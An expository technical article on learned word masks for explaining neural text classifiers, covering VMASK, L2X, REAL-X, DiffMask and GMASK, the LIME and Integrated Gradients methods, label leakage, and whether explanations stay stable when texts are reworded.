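# Learned word masks for explaining text classifiers, and whether they survive rewording

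## Background: word importance, masks and what it means for an explanation to be stable

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed categories, such as positive and negative for film reviews, or sport, business and politics for news items. Most text classifiers of the past ten years are neural networks, which are accurate but don't give reasons for their decisions. A word mask is one way to try to explain those decisions. It assigns each word a number between 0 and 1 and multiplies the word's input to the network by that number, so that some words pass unchanged, others are weakened and others are removed. When these numbers are learned through training, a high number should mark a word that the classifier relies on.

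Rewording a text can change which words an explanation marks as important, even when the classifier's prediction stays the same. If "fantastic" is the decisive word in a review and an editor changes it to "marvelous", one would expect "marvelous" to be decisive in the new version, but often it isn't. The fault may lie with the classifier, the explanation or the way people compare explanations, and it is hard to tell which.

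Most experiments in this area date from 2018 to 2024 and used classifiers that are small by 2026 standards. These were the LSTM, which processes a text word by word; the CNN, which responds to short runs of neighbouring words; and BERT, a pretrained transformer from 2018 in the same broad family as today's chatbots. Highlighting words is also no longer the only way to explain a language model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, discusses this approach alongside free-prose explanations and step-by-step reasoning traces, and notes that researchers have recently adapted word-importance methods to models that generate text.

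### What a mask does to a word

To classify the review "a fantastic movie", the classifier first looks up each word in a table to get its embedding, a list of numbers. Embeddings commonly have 300 numbers per word in an LSTM or CNN, and 768 in the standard BERT. Words that people use in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings. The classifier then combines the embeddings into a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

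A toy version fits on paper. Let each embedding have two numbers: (0, 0.1) for "a", (2, 0.6) for "fantastic" and (0.2, −0.4) for "movie". The toy network adds up the first numbers, which gives 2.2, ignores the second ones, and puts the sum s through the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The probability of "positive" comes out at 0.90. Now put a mask on "fantastic" and leave the other two words alone:

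| Mask on "fantastic" | Embedding that enters the network | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0.6) | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.3) | 0.77 |
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.55 |

A mask of 0 removes a word's content but keeps its position in the sentence, whereas deleting the word makes its neighbours adjacent. Researchers use both methods, and some instead replace the word with a marker for an unknown word. These methods do not always give the same results.

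A mask of 0.5 is harder to interpret, because it halves the embedding without changing its direction, and it is not obvious what half of "fantastic" means. The usual justification is probabilistic. In *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Chen and Ji (2020) draw a 0 or a 1 at random for each word during training. After training, they multiply the embedding by the expected value of the draw, which is the learned probability of keeping the word. A mask of 0.5 therefore represents a word that is kept half the time. This is an approximation, since a network's output for an averaged input generally differs from the average of its outputs. Even in the toy example, the average of the results with and without "fantastic" is 0.725, while the half-strength embedding gives 0.77.

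### Scores for a vocabulary, scores for a text

Chen and Ji's method, VMASK, ties the mask to the vocabulary by giving each word a single global importance score, so "cold" gets the same score in "a cold, lifeless thriller" and in "a thriller about the cold war". A local explanation scores the words of one particular text. For example, *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) trains a network to pick out the important words in each text separately. Global and local importance can differ, since a word that matters across a collection may not matter in a given sentence, and vice versa.

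A word's global score stays the same when the rest of the sentence changes, which is useful for stability. But replacing "fantastic" with "marvelous" can still change the score, because each word's score is looked up separately.

Methods also differ in whether they change the classifier. A post-hoc method explains a finished classifier without changing it. VMASK trains the mask and the classifier together, so its scores describe a new classifier trained with the mask. They can't explain why a spam filter already in use blocked a message.

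The case for training the two together is that ordinary training rewards only correct predictions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts that post-hoc methods can succeed, but argues that nothing guarantees this if the model never learned to support them. A theoretical result in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) points the same way. The paper calls an explanation informative if it narrows down the functions that the classifier could plausibly be computing, a test that an explanation can fail even when it is correct by its own definition. It proves that many popular methods fail this test on complex classifiers.

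A jointly trained mask still needs to be tested as an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs evidence, and that models described this way should face the same tests as post-hoc methods. Their cautionary example is attention, the weights many networks use to combine information from different words. Researchers long treated these weights as a built-in explanation, until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on that.

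### Two measuring tools: LIME and Integrated Gradients

To compare explanations before and after a rewording, experimenters need a method that works on any classifier, whether or not it contains a mask. They mostly use two post-hoc methods, both of which work by masking words and recording how the output changes.

LIME comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It represents a text as a row of ones, one per distinct word, and makes many damaged copies by switching random words to zero. The classifier f then gives a probability for each copy. In the toy example it returns 0.90 for the full review, 0.88 without "movie" and 0.55 without "fantastic". LIME then looks for the simple linear formula g, one weight per word, that best predicts these outputs. It does so by minimising

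$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

where z′ is the row of ones and zeros for the copy z, and π gives more weight to copies that stay close to the original text x. A cap K on the number of words keeps the result readable. The weights are the explanation, and here "fantastic" would get a large one and "movie" a small one. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same unchanged text can disagree. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, while *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty in its own right. A study that runs LIME on two wordings should therefore expect some difference even if the rewording had no effect at all.

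Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, involves no random draws. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input number changes slightly. The gradient at the text itself can mislead, because the output may have levelled off: once a review is 99.9% positive, a little more of "fantastic" makes no difference, though the word did all the work of getting there. So the method starts from a baseline x′ and accumulates gradients along the straight line to the actual input x:

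$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

For text, the usual baseline is an embedding of zeros for every word. Along the path, every word in the review has the same mask value α, which rises from 0 to 1. A word's importance is the sum of the results over the numbers in its embedding. In the toy example, "fantastic" gets 0.364, "movie" 0.036 and "a" 0. These sum to 0.40, the gap between the prediction for the review (0.90) and the prediction for the blank baseline (0.50). The importances always sum to this gap, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice they replace the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and they recommend checking that the importances still add up to the gap.

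Integrated Gradients is the only method in its class that satisfies completeness and a handful of similar requirements. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proofs of this fix the class and the path in advance, so the method still rests on assumptions. The baseline is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a text of all-zero embeddings is not a valid input, but defend using it as the baseline because unimportant words tend to end up with small embeddings.

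### Faithful is not the same as convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which are easy to confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human reader and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction.

An explanation can describe a classifier accurately and still seem implausible to a person. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that one of its predictions rested on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". That is an absurd way to recognise an atheist, but it was apparently what the classifier did, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation was valuable because its implausibility revealed that the classifier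 was relying on words unrelated to either subject.

An explanation that helps people without reflecting the classifier's reasoning is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the highlighted punctuation would warn them of bad predictions, yet none of the highlights would have anything to do with how the classifier reasons. So neither people's approval of an explanation nor their success in using it can establish that it is faithful. A mask that picks out "superb" and "dreadful" from film reviews is reassuring, but the classifier could still be using other words.

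Researchers can't directly compare an explanation with the network's true reasoning, so they use indirect tests. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many of these tests assume a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If that assumption holds, a method that gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs is unfaithful. This is the main argument for caring about stability.

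### Three ways to change a text

A synonym substitution replaces individual words with words of similar meaning and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. For example, in *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022) change "a gorgeous, high-spirited musical" to "a resplendent, high-spirited musical". They distinguish substitution from misspelling, deletion and inflection, which changes only a word's grammatical form.

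Inserting text adds anything from a short trigger phrase to an irrelevant sentence and leaves the original words unchanged. A paraphrase restates the whole sentence and can change its wording, order and length.

Substitutions, insertions and paraphrases differ in how easily the explanations can be compared afterwards. After a substitution, every old word has a counterpart in the same position, so "gorgeous" lines up with "resplendent". An insertion keeps all the old words but adds new ones and shifts the words that follow. After a paraphrase, there may be no sensible way to pair the words. For example, if "I was bored throughout" becomes "it never held my attention", no single word corresponds to "bored".

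Each claim that a rewording kept the meaning is also worth checking. In one early attempt, Atmakuri and colleagues took synonyms from WordNet, a large dictionary database, and turned "last year's taxes" into "endure year's taxes". They switched to embeddings trained to keep antonyms apart, which gave appropriate results for most examples.

Most studies of substitution choose replacements by adversarial search rather than at random. A program tries many replacements and keeps the ones that do the most damage, within limits on how far the text may change. The resulting text is called an adversarial example. This kind of search shows how much damage rewording can do, which may be far more than an ordinary person does by happening to write "marvelous".

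### The prediction can hold while the explanation moves

Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, illustrate the two kinds of stability with three classifiers and one positive film review, before and after a substitution. Model A changes its prediction. Model B predicts positive both times, but its key word according to Integrated Gradients changes from "clever" to "cinema". In Chen and Ji's terms, its "what" (the prediction) is right but its "how" (the reasoning) is wrong. Model C predicts positive both times for corresponding reasons. B and C do equally well on the usual test, which measures only predictions. But when Chen and Ji replace "dull" with "pesky" in a negative review, B misclassifies it, again because of "cinema".

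If the prediction flips, the explanation should change too. With model B, the prediction stays the same but the explanation changes, and this can be read in two ways. Chen and Ji attribute the change to the classifier. In their reading, B switched from relying on one word to relying on the other, and Integrated Gradients detected the switch. They explicitly set aside whether the explanation method itself can be trusted. Atmakuri and colleagues treat the same pattern as evidence against the explanation method.

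If Chen and Ji are right about B, then the assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg describe is false for B, because similar inputs led to the same decision by different routes. A faithful explanation would then have to be unstable. Sundararajan and colleagues had already run into this difficulty in 2017, when they found no empirical test that could distinguish a faulty model from a faulty attribution method. Explanation stability therefore depends on both the classifier and the method, and it takes further evidence to tell which one is responsible for a given result.

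### How to put numbers on it

After-attack accuracy measures how stable a classifier's predictions are. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 test reviews right, and an adversarial search then finds rewordings that make it misclassify 60 of those 90, its after-attack accuracy is 30%.

For explanations, the commonest measure is Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Say the original explanation ranks four words as "fantastic", "heart", "movie", "with", and the explanation of the reworded text ranks them "fantastic", "movie", "heart", "with". Four words make six pairs. Five pairs stand in the same order in both lists and one, "heart" and "movie", has swapped, so

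$$\tau = \frac{5-1}{6} \approx 0.67 .$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. Swapping the two least important words lowers tau as much as swapping the two most important. In a ranking of ten words, which has 45 pairs, one adjacent swap would lower tau from 1 to only 0.96.

Top-k intersection is the share of the k most important words that two explanations have in common, regardless of order. Suppose the top three words are "fantastic", "heart" and "movie" before the rewording and "marvelous", "heart" and "movie" after it. The score is 2/3 if only identical words match, and 1 if "marvelous" counts as a match for "fantastic". With k = 1, counting the synonym as a match raises the score from 0 to 1. Chen and Ji count synonyms as the same word in their 2022 experiments.

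*Improving Robustness Estimates in Natural Language Explainable AI* (Burger, 2025) instead gives partial credit based on how close the two words' embeddings are. In one of its examples, a patient's message is reworded so that "really sick" becomes "real sickly" and "worried" becomes "alarmed". The explanations for the two versions list seven words each and share four of ten distinct words, so their Jaccard index (shared words divided by all distinct words) is 0.40. Partial credit for synonyms raises the similarity to 0.64. The paper also reports a "Kendall" similarity of 0, but its formula counts the positions at which the lists differ, and these lists differ at all seven. The usual Kendall's tau compares the order of pairs of words. If each replaced word is matched to its replacement, 16 of the 21 pairs are in the same order in both lists, which gives a tau of 0.52. "Kendall" figures from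 different studies are therefore not always comparable.

The remaining two measures concern faithfulness, and each needs only one wording of the text. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, tracks how far the predicted class's probability falls as the top-ranked words disappear. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, define it for a text x as

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\bigl(f(x)-f(x_{1..k})\bigr),$$

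averaged over all test texts, where the second term is the probability after the k most important words have gone. They also print a worked case, a fragment of a real review: "The beautiful images and solemn words". The classifier gives it a 99.1% chance of being positive. Integrated Gradients ranks "beautiful" first, then "images", then "solemn", and deleting them one after another takes the probability to 98.6%, 96.4% and 88.0%. The falls are 0.5, 2.7 and 11.1 points, so with L = 3 the AOPC for this text is 14.3/4, or about 3.6 points. If a marker for an unknown word takes the place of each deleted word, the same ranking scores 7.9. Chen and Ji's 2020 description is simpler: the average fall once the top n words are gone, which here would be 11.1 points for n = 3. A higher AOPC is supposed to mean a more faithful explanation, though the possible range depends on the model, as *Normalized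 AOPC* (2024) shows, and heavily masked texts look like nothing the classifier met in training.

To measure post-hoc accuracy, Chen, Song and colleagues instead keep only the selected words, set all the others to zero, and check whether the classifier still gives the label it gave to the full text. If it does so for four reviews out of five, the post-hoc accuracy is 80%. Because the aim is to explain the classifier, a wrong label counts as a success if the classifier gives it again after masking.

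The same explanation can score poorly on AOPC and well on post-hoc accuracy. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful" and the explanation names only "superb", deleting that word may hardly change the probability because "wonderful" is still there, so the AOPC is low. But "superb" alone may be enough to produce the same label, which makes the post-hoc accuracy perfect. Sun calls the two properties comprehensiveness, meaning that removing the highlighted words hurts the prediction, and sufficiency, meaning that the highlighted words alone are enough to produce it.

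## Learning to Explain: a network that picks words for each text

Chen and colleagues devised post-hoc accuracy to test L2X, which they introduced in *Learning to Explain*. L2X trains a network to pick a few words from each text that are enough to reproduce the classifier's label. Because it chooses words separately for each text, it can keep "cold" in "a cold, lifeless thriller" and drop it in "a thriller about the cold war".

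L2X leaves the classifier unchanged and adds two networks, a selector and a predictor. The selector reads the whole text and scores every word. The k highest-scoring words stay, and zeros replace the embeddings of the rest. The predictor receives only this masked text and has to reproduce the classifier's probabilities for the full text. The two networks train together and need no human labels, because the classifier's outputs are the targets. After training, the selector alone can explain a new text in a single pass, whereas LIME would run the classifier thousands of times. Chen and Ji later compared VMASK with a retrained version of L2X, but the original is purely post-hoc.

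The user chooses one k for all texts, so a review that depends on one word still gets ten highlighted words if k is ten. The sharp cutoff can also make the highlights unstable. If the tenth and eleventh words have almost equal scores, a small change elsewhere in the review can change which of the two is highlighted.

### What the selector maximises

The selector is meant to maximise the mutual information between the kept words X_S and the classifier's output Y, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If a classifier labels half of all reviews positive, its output for an unseen review is uncertain by one bit. Kept words that always determine the output remove all of that uncertainty, while keeping only "the" in every review removes none.

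Up to a constant, the mutual information equals the average of log P(Y | X_S), where P(Y | X_S) is the probability of the output given only the kept words. Nobody can compute that probability exactly, since it means averaging the classifier's output over every text that could contain those words. Chen and colleagues put the predictor's estimate Q in its place:

$$I(X_S;Y)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log Q(Y\mid X_S)\bigr]+\text{const.}$$

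This is a lower bound because wrong probabilities never earn a better average log score than the right ones. The two sides are equal when the predictor is exactly right. Training pushes the bound up by adjusting both networks:

$$\max_{\theta,\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{y}P_m(y\mid X)\,\log g_\alpha(V_\theta\odot X,\;y)\Bigr].$$

Here P_m is the classifier and g is the predictor, with weights α. The selector, with weights θ, produces the mask V, which multiplies each word's embedding. Suppose the classifier gives a review a 0.9 chance of being positive. If the selector keeps only "movie" and the predictor can do no better than 0.5, the sum is −0.69. If it keeps "fantastic" and the predictor reaches 0.8, the sum is −0.36. The best possible value, for a predictor that also outputs 0.9, is −0.33.

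### Getting a gradient through a choice

Neural networks are trained with gradients, which show how to adjust each weight to improve the objective. Choosing words by score gives no such direction. If "fantastic" has a score of 2.0 and "movie" 1.5, raising "movie" to 1.6 doesn't change the selection, so the gradient is zero. When "movie" overtakes "fantastic", the selection changes abruptly. Trying every selection is also infeasible, since there are about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ ways to keep ten words out of 400.

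L2X gets round this with the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, which comes from Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. It starts from an exact way of drawing one item at random. For each word, take a random number u between 0 and 1, turn it into noise g = −log(−log u), and add the noise to the logarithm of the word's probability p. The word with the largest total wins, and over many draws each word wins in proportion to its probability. Picking the winner is still a jump, so the relaxation replaces it with a smooth formula that gives every word a share:

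$$y_i=\frac{\exp\bigl((\log p_i+g_i)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_j \exp\bigl((\log p_j+g_j)/\tau\bigr)}.$$

One draw for "a fantastic movie" might go like this:

| | "a" | "fantastic" | "movie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability p | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Random number u | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Noise g | 0.37 | 0.09 | 1.03 |
| log p + g | −1.94 | −0.42 | −0.17 |
| Mask at τ = 1 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Mask at τ = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

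"Movie" wins this time, as it should in 30% of draws. The masks now change smoothly with the probabilities, so the gradient can pass from the predictor back to the selector. When the temperature τ is low, the mask values are close to 0 or 1, but the gradients vary widely from draw to draw. Raising τ steadies the gradients but makes the mask values nearly equal across words. Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and lower it during training, while Chen and colleagues fix τ at 0.1.

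To keep k words, L2X makes k such draws and gives each word the highest of its k mask values. The same word can be selected in more than one draw, so the k draws together sometimes keep fewer than k words. After training, L2X stops adding noise, and the explanation is the k words with the highest scores. The mask used in training therefore differs slightly from the one in the explanation. In the draw above, for example, "fantastic" was not selected, but 8% of its embedding still reached the predictor.

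### Ten words from a film review

Chen and colleagues tested L2X on IMDB, a set of 50,000 film reviews averaging 231 words, split equally between training and testing. The classifier was a small CNN with 90% accuracy, and the selector kept ten words per review. Given only those ten words, the CNN chose the same label as it had given the full review for over 90% of the test reviews.

Learning to Explain also showed the ten words to crowd workers, who had to guess the sentiment of 500 reviews. Their guesses agreed with the CNN's label 84.4% of the time, slightly more than the 83.3% recorded for people who read the full reviews. This comparison slightly favors L2X, because it excluded reviews that looked neutral from the ten words. A second experiment used an LSTM that reads a review sentence by sentence, and the selector kept one whole sentence. From that sentence alone, the LSTM gave its original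 label for 84.4% of reviews (84.9% in the paper's results table), and people agreed with the LSTM's label for 77.4%.

The crowd workers' scores show that the words are plausible, but not that they are faithful. The CNN's own score is better evidence of faithfulness, since it shows that ten words are usually sufficient. But the paper gives no IMDB figure for LIME or for ten randomly picked words, so it is hard to say how much of the 90% is due to the selector.

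### When the choice of words gives away the answer

The objective rewards any selection from which the predictor can predict the output, even if the kept words are not the evidence for it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that this allows label leakage, in which the selector, which reads the whole text, predicts the class itself and encodes it in its choice of words. Select-then-predict models, in which the predictor is the classifier, run the same risk.

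Four two-word reviews are enough to show it. The selector may keep one word of each.

| Review | Class | Word kept |
|---|---|---|
| very good | positive | very |
| not bad | positive | not |
| not good | negative | good |
| very bad | negative | bad |

Every word occurs once in a positive review and once in a negative one, so a single word by itself predicts the label no better than chance. Yet the predictor can be right every time if the selector picks "very" or "not" from positive reviews and "good" or "bad" from negative ones, because the predictor can learn which words go with each label. The selector then gets a perfect score, even though it gives the word "good" as the explanation for why "not good" is negative.

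Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, define this formally using conditional dependence. Here, you can tell a review's class from the fact that the selector kept "good", even though the word's presence in the review gives no information about the class. They found that explanations from a large language model also leak in this sense.

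Something similar can happen in real training. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on MNIST, a set of small handwritten digit images, to select one of the 784 pixels in each image. The predictor identified the digit from that pixel with 96.0% accuracy. A single pixel's value can't distinguish ten digits, so the information must have come from the pixel's location. To confirm this, they trained another network, EVAL-X, on images with random pixels missing. EVAL-X was trained separately from the selector, so it could not have learned the selector's code. Its accuracy on the same single pixels was 11.4%, barely above chance.

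Leakage can also lead L2X to leave out a word that determines how the others should be read. The same paper uses artificial data in which each example has eleven numbers, and the sign of the eleventh determines which of the other ten matter. The eleventh number is therefore important in every case, but L2X selected it in only 24%, 31% and 62% of cases on three versions of the data. L2X could omit it because the predictor could infer its sign from which other numbers were selected. In a review, a word like "supposedly" could have the same role as the eleventh number.

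The 90% on IMDB came from the original CNN, which took no part in the selector's training and so could not have learned a private code. An arbitrary code would probably have failed that test. But the test would not catch a milder form of leakage, in which the selector keeps real evidence for only one side. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives the example of a hospital note that includes the phrase "denies chest pain". Based on the full note, the patient has a 55% chance of readmission, but without "denies" the chance may appear to be 80%. The label is the same either way, so post-hoc accuracy would count the selection as a success. Methods that explain one chosen class, such as LIME and Integrated Gradients, can mislead in the same way.

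### REAL-X: a predictor that can't learn the code

The remedy that Jethani and colleagues proposed in 2021, REAL-X, trains the predictor on inputs from which coin tosses have removed about half the features (for a text, half the words). Since the tosses have nothing to do with the content, the pattern of gaps carries no information, and the predictor can only learn from the words that remain. The selector then trains against this predictor, with a penalty λ for each word it keeps in place of a fixed k:

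$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log q_\theta(y\mid m(x,r))\bigr],\qquad r_i\sim\text{Bernoulli}(0.5),$$

$$\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log q_\theta(y\mid m(x,s))-\lambda\,\lVert s\rVert_0\bigr],\qquad s\sim q_\beta(s\mid x).$$

Here q_θ is the predictor, q_β is the selector, and m(x, s) is the text x with the words that s drops blanked out. The predictor's objective uses only random masks r, so the selector's choices never affect what the predictor learns.

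Across the four reviews, "very" alone comes from a positive review as often as from a negative one, so this predictor outputs 0.5 for it. Keeping one word then scores −0.69 − λ, which is worse than the −0.69 for keeping nothing. Keeping both words scores −2λ, so when λ is below about 0.35, the selector scores highest by keeping both, which is the right explanation of "not good".

REAL-X selected the eleventh number in 100% of cases on all three artificial data sets. On the digits, EVAL-X correctly identified 86.7% from the pixels that REAL-X kept. This test favors REAL-X, because EVAL-X is trained in almost the same way as REAL-X's own predictor. But two radiologists also ranked the explanations of 50 chest X-rays, and they gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 out of four, against 3.57 for L2X. REAL-X gave up a little accuracy, scoring 93.8% on the digits against 96.0% for L2X. None of these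 experiments used text.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, did use text, and they found a way to fool EVAL-X. They took a BERT classifier of film reviews with 92.5% accuracy, noted its predicted label for each review, and highlighted the words in the review that are most typical of that label in the training data. The highlighting used nothing else from the classifier. EVAL-X still reached 83.7% accuracy from ten such words and 92.4% from a hundred, close enough to the classifier's own accuracy to avoid suspicion. Long reviews contain many words that suggest one label or the other, so a selector can nearly always find some that match a label already predicted. These words are real evidence for the label, but nothing shows that the classifier relied on them. REAL-X trains its selector against a predictor of the same type, so it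 probably has the same weakness.

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) again trains both networks together, but fills the gaps with random values of the same feature instead of zeros. In the four reviews, "very" plus a gap becomes "very good" or "very bad" at random, and a gap plus "bad" becomes "very bad" or "not bad". The predictor then receives each of the four reviews equally often from either class, which removes the code. On artificial data like that of 2021, L2X found the deciding number in about 58% of cases, and REAL-X and *Hide&Seek* in 100%. *Hide&Seek* took five seconds and REAL-X 76. The other tests used credit records, digits and gene data, so it is unclear how well the method works on sentences, where random words in the gaps could easily turn a review into nonsense.

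### Soft masks and hard choices

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, do without a second predictor. They feed the masked text back into the original classifier, which is frozen and so cannot adapt to a code. Their method, DiffMask, predicts the mask from the classifier's hidden states, the vectors its layers compute. It drops as many words as it can while keeping the output within a set margin of the original, and replaces them with a learned vector. They use hidden states because a sufficient set of words can be smaller than the set the classifier used. In one of their tests, a network decides whether a row of digits has more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest sufficient input always returns a single digit, though the network must have counted all the 8s and 1s. DiffMask keeps all of them. On a BERT sentiment classifier,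 DiffMask removed 46.3% of the input tokens (words or pieces of words) without lowering the classifier's score. Its masks can be exactly zero during training, which De Cao and colleagues insist on because "any non-zero value corresponds to a leak of information".

*What You Read is What You Classify* (Berman, Merritt and colleagues, 2026) shows how large that leak can be. It trains a mask network on a frozen classifier of DNA sequences. The classifier receives a sequence as about 250 tokens of six DNA letters each and assigns it to one of 4 superkingdoms, one of 55 phyla and one of 1,878 genera. The mask network, a small LSTM, gives each token a value between 0 and 1 that multiplies its embedding. Training rewards a mask for preserving the right answer, for leaving the classifier uncertain when inverted, for being small, and for changing little between neighbouring tokens.

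The results are in balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy over classes so that rare ones count as much as common ones:

| Input to the classifier | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.05% | 97.39% | 71.67% |
| Continuous mask | 98.39% | 95.51% | 69.88% |
| Mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.42% | 52.6% | 40.86% |
| Inverse of the continuous mask | 46.70% | 28.21% | 5.71% |
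| Inverse of the rounded mask | 44.85% | 26.20% | 4.92% |

With the continuous mask, the classifier does almost as well as on the full sequence. But the mean mask value was 0.73, and most of the low values were above zero, so the classifier was still receiving nearly all of the input at reduced strength. Rounding the mask removes the tokens with values below 0.5, about a third of the total, and superkingdom accuracy falls by 22 points, which shows that the classifier had been using a good deal of information from tokens the mask marked as less important.

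A weakened embedding still points in its original direction, so it still identifies the token. In the toy network from the background section, "fantastic" at half strength gave a probability of 0.77, compared with 0.55 without it. Many transformers also rescale the vectors inside each layer to a standard size, which can undo part of the weakening. A soft mask like this gives a ranking or a weighting. Calling it a selection requires showing that the classifier can do without the low-weighted tokens, and here it couldn't.

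Part of the fall in accuracy might come from the blanks, which are unlike anything in the training data. Berman and colleagues checked this by extracting the kept stretches and classifying each one separately, without blanks. Superkingdom accuracy was 69.98%, so the blanks are probably not the main cause, although short fragments are unfamiliar inputs too. The mask does capture some information about importance, since the classifier does far better on the kept tokens than on the dropped ones. But the kept tokens make up about two thirds of the sequence and the dropped ones only one third, so it would have been fairer to compare the kept tokens with a random two thirds.

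Despite the paper's title, the experiment used no natural language, and Berman and colleagues leave text to future work. Hardening the mask may well lose less on film reviews, since ten words were usually enough for the CNN on IMDB.

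## GMASK: masks over groups of related words in sentence pairs

Some tasks require a classifier to compare two sentences instead of judging a single text such as a film review. In natural language inference, the classifier decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. In paraphrase identification, it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. The evidence in these tasks is often a relation between words. For example, if the premise is "The man sleeps" and the hypothesis is "The man runs", the contradiction comes from "sleeps" and "runs" together, not from either word alone.

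*Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2021) introduced GMASK (Group Mask), a post-hoc method for explaining predictions on sentence pairs. GMASK puts related words from the two sentences into a group and measures what the group as a whole contributes to the prediction. Hanjie Chen and Yangfeng Ji, two of the paper's seven authors, also devised VMASK.

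### Why not score every pair of words?

A toy classifier might give the sentence pair "The man sleeps" and "The man runs" a 0.90 probability of contradiction, but only 0.20 if "sleeps", "runs" or both are missing. Removing either word lowers the probability by 0.70, so a method that deletes one word at a time gives both words the same high score. It would give the same scores to two words that mattered for unrelated reasons.

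An interaction score can tell these cases apart. For two words a and b in a text x, it is

$$I_{ab}=f(x)-f(x\setminus a)-f(x\setminus b)+f(x\setminus\{a,b\}),$$

where the backslash means "without". Here it comes to 0.90 − 0.20 − 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.70. If the words contributed separately, so that losing both cost exactly the sum of losing each, it would be zero.

The same problem can occur within one sentence. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words, such as LIME, attribute the positive classification to "never" and "fails" separately, though the praise comes from the two words together.

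The number of classifier runs needed to score every pair grows quickly with text length. The formula needs one run on the full text, one without each word and one without each pair. Two 20-word sentences need 1 + 40 + 400 = 441 runs, which is manageable given that LIME uses thousands, but two 250-word passages would need 63,001. Those runs cover only pairs, each tested with all the other words present. Groups of three or more words would need far more runs, and even 400 pair scores are too many for anyone to read.

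Searching for interactions takes less computation than it did in 2021. SPEX relies on the observation that only a few combinations of words usually have much effect, and it chooses its masks with an error-correcting code so that it can find those combinations in a limited number of runs. It handles about 1,000 inputs, where earlier interaction methods managed about 20. SPEX still needs around 20,000 runs, but *ProxySPEX* (2025) needs about a tenth as many because it uses the fact that important large combinations tend to contain important smaller ones. Both methods need only the model's outputs, whereas training a mask by gradient requires access to the classifier's internals.

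### From groups to word scores

GMASK has to learn which words of a sentence pair belong together and how much each group matters. A small version with three groups shows how this can produce a mask. Each word has a probability of belonging to each group, and each group has a probability of being the important one:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group importance** | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | |
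| "The" (premise) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| "man" (premise) | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| "sleeps" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| "The" (hypothesis) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| "man" (hypothesis) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| "runs" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.66 |

GMASK samples a mask by drawing a group for every word and then drawing one important group. Words in that group get a mask of 1 and the others get 0. As in L2X, training needs something like the Gumbel-softmax relaxation to pass a gradient through these draws.

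A word's score is its overall chance of surviving:

$$s_i=\sum_{g}P(Z_i=g)\,P(G=g).$$

Here Z_i is the group of word i and G is the important group. For "sleeps", the sum is 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.73.

"Sleeps" and "runs" both score high because they probably belong to group 1, but their scores are not identical. "Man" appears in both sentences and gets a separate score in each.

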